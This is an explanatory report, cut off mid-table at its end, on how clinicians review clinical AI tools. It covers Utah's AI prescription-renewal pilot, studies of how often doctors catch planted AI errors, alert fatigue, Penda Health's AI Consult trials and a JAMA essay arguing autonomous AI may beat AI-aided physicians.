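# Human oversight of clinical AI tools when no clinician reviews their outputs

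## What does it mean for no clinician to review an AI tool's output?

Clinical AI tools are software that reads medical images, estimates a patient's risk, answers health questions or recommends treatment. Makers design most of them to work under a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) who reviews each output and decides what to do with it. "Human oversight" covers that arrangement and looser ones, such as auditing a sample of decisions afterward. Some tools now reach patients without a clinician checking each result, sometimes because the maker intended this and sometimes because nobody really carries out a check that exists on paper.

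### One renewal, three arrangements

Suppose a patient in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. She can call her doctor's office and wait or, since early 2026, use an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews prescriptions under a special agreement with the state. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, sets out the steps. She opens a web page, proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name matches hers and searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for any newer prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It compares her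 answers with clinical guidelines and either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may not change the dose or start a new drug.

Suppose the software approves the renewal. In one arrangement, a licensed doctor reads the file before anything goes to the pharmacy, as the agreement requires for the first 250 patients. That doctor is a **human in the loop**, a person who must approve each output before it takes effect. The software is working as a **co-pilot**, which drafts or suggests and leaves the decision to a clinician. If the software has missed something, the doctor can stop the renewal before the patient takes any tablets.

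Alternatively, the approval goes straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review such decisions later. Under the agreement, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. This makes the doctor a **human on the loop**, someone who monitors the tool while it acts alone or checks a sample afterwards, and who can step in.

If sampling is also removed, nobody reviews the tool's output. For blood pressure drugs, this was still hypothetical in February 2026, according to *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). No product cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, was prescribing without oversight. An **autonomous tool** is one whose output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving that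 case. Software that sends a prescription renewal to the pharmacy by itself is therefore autonomous, whether or not anyone samples its decisions later.

Some of the disagreement in this field is about how terms are used. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who can change, approve or carry out an individual decision as being in the loop, even someone who approves everything unread. They also point out that the boundaries of the loop are a choice. For example, a lift has no human operator if its task is moving between floors, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. The lisinopril renewal has the same ambiguity. A doctor wrote the original prescription. A pharmacist fills the new one, knows that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. These people offer some protection, but none of them has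 to approve the decision to renew.

A doctor might not add much to a request this routine. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the licensing of doctors, warned in April that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years. The lisinopril patient might honestly report that her drug is working even though she hasn't measured her blood pressure since spring. Waiting for a doctor also has risks. A speaker quoted in Medical Economics (2026) described someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, raising the risk of a stroke or heart attack.

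Many of the newer tools, including medical chatbots, are built on a **large language model** (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and produces free-form answers. An LLM can produce a fluent answer to nearly any question, so designers have to add ways for the tool to escalate or abstain. **Escalation** means handing a case from the tool to a clinician or an emergency service. For example, Doctronic's system sends the case to a provider with a Utah licence if Surescripts shows a newer lisinopril prescription at a different dose. **Abstention** means that the tool declines to decide a case because it is too uncertain or the case is out of scope. A tool can abstain without escalating. If Doctronic's system cannot match the name on the bottle to the patient, it tells her that it cannot help and gives her a technical support address, which avoids a bad renewal but leaves her without tablets.

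### Counting the errors

Escalation protects only patients whose cases the software flags as difficult. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 renewal requests, 50 are unsafe to approve as they stand.

| | Software escalates | Software approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe to renew | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe to renew | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of unsafe requests that the software escalates, here 45 of 50, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of safe requests that it lets through, here 855 of 950, also 90%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of escalated requests that are unsafe, here 45 of 140, or 32%. The same measures apply to image-reading tools, with "has the disease" in place of "unsafe to renew".

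Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the problem is. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were unsafe, the same software would escalate 9 of them along with 99 safe ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 8%. The doctor receiving these escalations would see eleven false alarms for every real one, which leads to alert fatigue.

The five unsafe renewals in the table matter most for oversight. If a doctor must approve every renewal, the outcome depends on the doctor's **catch rate**, the share of the tool's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. At a catch rate of 60%, the doctor stops three of the five unsafe renewals and misses two. If reviewers only check a random 10% sample of the approvals afterward, all five go through, and there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them. If no one checks, the same five go through, and only a complaint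 or an injury would bring them to light. Sampling therefore does little for that month's patients, but over many months it can show how the software performs, which is useful if someone acts on the findings.

### How the reviewer goes missing

The most visible case is a tool designed to act alone. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, gives a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation. Crootof and colleagues called it one of the few systems that do this, and noted that it carries malpractice insurance for that reason. Such tools are attractive because they can improve access to care. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Law that a tool built to stand in for an eye specialist loses its value if a specialist still has to confirm each result.

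A clinician can also be absent because the patient uses the tool directly. The only person checking the answer is then the patient, who may not know enough to judge it. In Price's example, a person photographs a lesion on their arm and an AI system diagnoses it as "precancerous," with no dermatologist to confirm the diagnosis. Chatbots normally work this way. Doctronic's general health assistant, which is separate from the renewal service, is free and anonymous by default, and users can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor. PHTI reports that most people who turn to chatbots for mental health support use general-purpose LLMs, which were not designed for medicine.

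A lack of review is harder to notice when a clinician is present but approves outputs without reading them. In a Lancet viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a post on a health information forum, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that review often becomes "cursory approvals" under time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong). AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, observes that the clinicians who save the most time with AI are those who defer to it, and they are also the least likely to catch its mistakes. Those who check everything may save no time. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and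 a practical ability to intervene. A signature doesn't show that the reviewer had any of these. The Utah agreement protects doctors from state licensing action when they are only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deal with the patient.

Finally, a clinician may review the output only after it has taken effect. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), puts the second-phase review "soon after the prescription is issued". How soon the review needs to happen depends on the drug and the patient. Patients can often recover from a week on an unsuitable blood pressure tablet, but if a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, a review the next morning may be too late to help them.

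A single product can combine several of these. In its later phases, the Utah system would deal directly with patients and act alone on most requests. Doctors would review a fraction of its decisions, some of them weeks later.

### Why the clinician became the safeguard

Laws written long before clinical AI tools let only certain professionals prescribe, so any system that recommended a prescription drug already needed a human to prescribe it, as Crootof and colleagues note. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) traces the newer idea of a "clinician in the loop" to engineering. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. The idea seems sensible on its face, because a clinician may know things about the patient that the software was never given, and can explain a decision or take responsibility for it.

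Regulation then gave makers a reason to keep a clinician reviewing the output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, software that supports a professional's decision can fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes how the FDA tried to make such review realistic in its 2022 guidance. The software could not be for time-critical decisions, because people in a hurry rely on it, or offer a single recommendation, because people tend to defer to one. It also had to supply enough information for a reader to evaluate the advice. But the exemption depends on what the maker intends, and Crootof and colleagues stress that the statute does not require the software to need a reviewer in order to work.

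Developers also have less reason to build a tool that diagnoses by itself if they can pass the blame to a doctor. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis from an algorithm is more likely to be liable than the developer, though Crootof and colleagues call the law on this uncertain. They borrow Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Caution is probably another reason. "We don't like autonomy here," one participant said in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI for health care.

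*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) divides governance into central review by bodies such as the FDA, local review by the hospital that buys the tool, and whatever is left to the individual in the room. Many smaller hospitals lack the expertise and staff for local testing, so more of the work falls to that individual. One case that Price cites shows why local checks are needed. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings.

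Designers tend to assume that the reviewer is a well-trained doctor with enough time. This assumption carries over into a product's **intended use**, the maker's formal statement of what a device does, for whom, and under whose supervision. If that statement includes a doctor, the maker can test the software's accuracy on past cases and rely on the doctor to catch errors. It may never measure how many errors real reviewers catch when they are busy, or what happens when the user is a patient who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In the table's example, the maker can report 90% sensitivity without anyone knowing how many of the five missed cases would reach a patient. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price proposes that the FDA and medical organisations test how tools perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts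 audit random samples once the tools are on the market.

### Why the question became practical

For years, mostly lawyers and researchers debated this question. Three developments made it a practical one in 2025 and 2026. First, clinicians were scarce. Doctronic's proposal cites reporting that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and PHTI estimates that about 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, with only one in four having it under control. Second, people were consulting chatbots without waiting for anyone's approval, and Doctronic alone reported more than 14 million chats since September 2023. Third, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 for what state officials describe as the first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. *Is AI ready to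 refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. By October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) could describe pilots from four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

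## How reliably do clinicians catch AI errors when they do review?

How many errors get past review depends on three numbers. Suppose a tool handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong, and its reviewers have a catch rate of c. The number of errors that reach patients is then:

N × e × (1 − c)

If an AI tool handles 10,000 cases with a 2% error rate, it makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 50% of them leave 100 uncorrected. A tool with a 1% error rate and no reviewer would also leave 100. This calculation excludes any errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct outputs.

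An error rate of 2% is realistic for some tools. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung tissue with AI help, and the prediction they were shown was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, can have a much higher error rate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined three scribes already on the market, whose makers offer reassurance that a clinician signs every note. It found important errors in 24.8% of notes, not counting invented names and dates, because a linked patient record would have supplied the real ones. At that rate, 2,480 of every 10,000 notes would contain important errors, and if clinicians caught half of these notes, 1,240 would remain in patients' records.

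To measure c, someone has to watch people review outputs while knowing which ones are wrong.

### Experiments with known errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before sending it. On average they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four.

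Some of these errors were dangerous. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and general advice on stomach viruses for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 doctors flagged the draft about the child. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. With 20 doctors and four errors, the estimate is rough, but if doctors caught one third of the 200 errors in the 10,000 cases above, 133 would reach patients.

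Qazi and colleagues tested whether training helps. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

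The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group given some faulty ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages probably understate the effect of the errors, because three of the second group's cases also had error-free recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, but not whether these doctors would have done better alone.

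Radiologists also miss AI errors when they read images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

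Researchers who plant errors may choose ones that are unusually hard or unusually easy to spot. Two experiments from 2026 instead used errors that the tools made themselves. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an LLM system that looks up dermatology texts and cites them in its answers. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. Each doctor answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

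CORA raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong, doctors who already had the right answer kept it in 64.6% of cases. The paper's counts also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the doctor finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, or 34%. In most of the other 61, the doctor had been wrong from the start.

Doctors miss some AI errors because of the limits of their own knowledge, though people often attribute every miss to automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tried to separate the two causes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. An AI assistant produced diagnoses throughout, but the doctors saw them in only some of the consultations. When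 the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden.

So a good part of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point gap is consistent with automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The assistant did improve accuracy overall, though one author works for its maker. A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the tool is a weak check on it, even when reading carefully. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats c as a property of the reviewer, when c also depends on which errors the tool makes.

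*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several measurements of how often reviewers notice omissions. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions in one study, and twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The paper treats the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound, and missing words are easier to spot than missing clinical facts. The 50% in the worked example is therefore fair for an attentive reviewer with good materials, and probably generous for a doctor clearing an inbox.

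Evidence from real wards also suggests that clinicians miss AI errors, though it rarely shows what share they catch. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, piloted AI-written summaries of hospital stays for 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians. The senior doctors who read the notes next found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones, so the residents edited the AI summaries less often partly because they had missed errors.

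### What lowers the catch rate

The rarity of errors is probably the most important factor that these experiments fail to reproduce. Errors affected 22% of the drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 30% of the later mammograms in the radiology experiment, and half of the cases for the doctors who got faulty advice in the Pakistan trial. A reviewer of a tool with a 2% error rate would read 49 good outputs, on average, for every bad one. Biro and colleagues suggested that even in their study, the run of sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. A June 2026 commentary in Medical Economics describes a pilot of an AI scribe in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without edits. Most of those unedited notes were presumably fine, which is why people stop checking.

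If catch rates do fall as errors become rarer, improving a tool has less effect than the formula predicts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, and the catch rate drops from 50% to 20% because reviewers see fewer errors. Out of 10,000 cases, 80 errors would reach patients instead of 100, a reduction of only a fifth even though the tool makes half as many errors. A hospital that measured c only once, when it bought the tool, would not notice that it had fallen.

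Seeing the AI's answer first also seems to matter. A doctor who reads "stomach virus" before reading the child's symptoms has a ready explanation for them and may look for support instead of alternatives, which psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to have the doctor commit to an answer first. Doctors did this in the study by Chanda and colleagues, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This is mild evidence that order matters less than expected for overall accuracy, but overall accuracy can rise while doctors still accept the AI's worst mistakes.

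Fluent text is a plausible third cause. Readers are more likely to scrutinize a badly written draft, but an LLM writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this effect directly. The nearest evidence concerns citations. When Chanda's doctors judged that none of the sources supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, but the difference is large, which is a problem for designers because citations are supposed to make checking easier. Citations did help when CORA was right, since doctors were also much more likely to accept a correction that seemed to have support.

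Explaining an AI's recommendations may not help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for each recommendation did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more to an output when it is hard to verify. A doctor can check a drug dose against a reference in seconds, but may be unable to check a risk score calculated from hundreds of variables while at the bedside.

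Time pressure comes up in almost every discussion of the subject but has been studied less in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found safety concerns in 31 of them and lists time pressure as one factor that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so extra time does not solve the problem on its own. But a shortage of time is unlikely to help, especially when proper checking takes longer than doing the work from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study which found that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than they would have spent writing it themselves.

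Clinicians may respond by ignoring the tool. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Errors in unused drafts don't harm anyone, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave staff more to read.

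Doctors can be helped to catch more errors. Qazi and colleagues followed their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged across three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals direct attention to the doubtful cases, so doctors need not be equally suspicious of all of them. However, this depends on the other models detecting the first model's errors. If all four models shared an error, it would get a green light, and the doctor would have even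 less reason to question it.

### Alert fatigue

Many clinical AI tools monitor patient records rather than draft text. They interrupt a clinician when something looks wrong, and the clinician decides whether to act. Reviewing these alerts poses a different problem from reviewing drafts, because most of the alerts may be false alarms. **Alert fatigue** is the decline in response to warnings that comes with receiving many unhelpful ones.

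Suppose a tool monitors 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. With a sensitivity of 80%, it raises an alert for 80 of the 100 patients with the condition. With a specificity of 90%, it also raises an alert for 990 of the 9,900 patients without it. Staff therefore receive 1,070 alerts, about 1 in 13 of which is correct.

A nurse who is new to the system will probably respond to each alert by going to the bed, taking observations and perhaps calling a doctor. Twelve times out of thirteen she finds nothing wrong, and each check takes time away from other patients. After some weeks she starts to glance at the record first, and later she closes alerts out of habit, including the true ones, because they look the same as the false ones. If staff end up acting on half of the alerts and cannot tell which are real, only 40 of the 100 sick patients benefit, even though the tool's sensitivity,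 measured on stored data, is still 80%.

A less sensitive tool can therefore help more patients. The second column below shows the same tool with a stricter threshold. The share of alerts that staff act on is an assumption in both columns.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alerts | 990 | 198 |
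| Alerts per true case | 13.4 | 4.3 |
| Share of alerts acted on | 50% | 90% |
| Sick patients who benefit | 40 | 54 |

Hospitals had this problem long before LLMs, with software that warns about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. We can't tell whether an override rate is a problem without knowing how many of the alerts deserved a response. In the first column of the table, for example, 93% of the alerts are false, so a perfect clinician would override 93% of them.

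Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known case for AI alerts, because early antibiotics save lives and the early signs are vague. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Epic has revised the model since the version tested.

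Another sepsis tool, TREWS, has a better record. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on its use in five hospitals. They studied patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment. The alerts may not explain the whole difference, because clinicians may respond fastest to the patients whose sepsis is most obvious, or when the ward is quiet. Still, the result is consistent with alerts helping little unless a clinician believes them and acts.

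### Tiered alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, designed a tool called AI Consult to address this problem. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement, since the LLM checks the clinician's work and the clinician then decides whether its feedback is right. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback in the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow displays a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge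 before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

Much of the work went into setting the alert thresholds. In early testing the tool issued red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. This was reasonable in principle, but a busy clinic couldn't act on so many alerts, so Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered red alerts. The designers first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the tool's advice may be better protected when that advice is bad, but they also find it harder to accept when it is good.

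Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the raters and employed several of the authors. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly about whether a record contained an error.

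The tool had little effect at first. In the first month, clinicians with access finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the tool ran with its alerts hidden. Penda then fixed delays in the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% for clinicians with access and stayed at 40% for those whose alerts were hidden. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards. The benefit therefore came from the alerts combined with management's efforts to get clinicians to read them, and a hospital that buys only the software should expect a smaller benefit.

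In a later and larger test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the group with the tool. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives for using the tool.

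The trial also provides some of the best recent data on how clinicians respond to AI alerts. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

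The 23% rate of complete override is low compared with the older drug alerts, and a likely reason is that a much higher share of these alerts were useful. In the 2025 study, between 35% and 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool started with a red alert, which suggests that people tolerate frequent interruptions if the alerts are usually right. But clinicians still failed to act fully on most of the good advice, even though the system was designed to avoid alert fatigue and forced them to open every red alert.

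### Is review only symbolic?

Two critiques in leading medical journals in 2026 conclude that regulators rely too heavily on review by clinicians. In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Even though she has noticed the possible error, overriding the tool means more work and legal risk for her than agreeing with it. Doctors in the simulated experiments don't risk a lawsuit, so real catch rates may be lower.

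In a Lancet viewpoint summarised by HIFA, Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". Part of their argument concerns time and automation bias, but another part would hold even for an attentive reviewer. Some harms fall mainly on particular groups of patients, and a clinician reviewing one case at a time can't see a pattern that appears only across thousands. For instance, a tool that slightly underestimates pain in one group might never produce an output that looks wrong by itself. They add that in poorer countries, where clinicians see very many patients, oversight that relies on a person always being available is unrealistic and may increase risk. Their proposals include giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

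The main reply to critics of clinician review is a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health summarises. They accept that putting a clinician in the loop is not enough, but argue that review can work if clinicians have knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. Institutions would have to provide for these from when they buy a tool until they retire it. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both want to stop relying on the vigilance of individuals, but they differ on whether review is worth fixing.

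The experiments give each of the four conditions some support, but no study here has tested them all together. General knowledge of AI is clearly not enough, as the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in it. Knowledge about the particular case helped more in the follow-up trial, where a warning light flagged the recommendations to doubt. In the thyroid example, which concerns authority, a specialist may be formally free to override a tool and still face negative consequences each time she does. Penda's designers encountered the fourth condition when they found that a warning at the pharmacy stage came too late for the clinician to use comfortably.

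The time needed for review most directly threatens the case for buying the tool. If a proper check takes three minutes, reviewing 10,000 outputs takes 500 hours. If 200 of those outputs contain errors and clinicians catch half of them, each error caught takes five hours of review. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed cases of ketoacidosis, but excessive if they are typing mistakes. If the tool improves until it makes only 20 errors, each error caught takes 50 hours, even if clinicians still catch half of them.

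## Can a reviewing clinician make an AI tool's results worse?

Clinicians who review an AI tool's outputs miss some errors, and they sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong decision, a mistake called a **wrongful override**. If a tool is accurate enough, wrongful overrides can outnumber the errors that reviewers correct.

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay whose argument depends on the possibility that clinicians who review an AI tool's results make them worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, a technology executive; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, an investor. They were answering Robert Wachter, a doctor who predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will give the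 best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

### The argument for leaving AI alone

The essay's reasoning has four steps:

1. LLMs already match or beat licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because the models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
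3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. A clinician who stays to correct the AI's errors will therefore probably make its results worse.

The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies comparing AI systems with doctors or standard care. In 159 simulated consultations, assessors rated AMIE, a conversational system from Google, favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult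 cases, though those doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet to consult. In one trial, which involved real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

The authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis to support the claim that AI alone outperforms a clinician working with AI. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. The authors draw an analogy to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. For years afterwards the best teams combined people with computers, but by 2017 computers alone had overtaken those teams.

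Two of the authors have a commercial interest in regulators accepting their conclusion, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Neal Khosla has written that Curai's mission was to prove that AI "could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine".

### When review adds more errors than it removes

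With an error rate of e and a catch rate of c, a share e(1 − c) of cases stays wrong after review. Reviewers also wrongly override a share f of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is e, so review helps only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

The left side is the errors that reviewers remove, and the right side is the errors they add. The table applies this comparison to 10,000 cases in which reviewers correct half of the tool's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs.

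| | Less accurate tool | More accurate tool |
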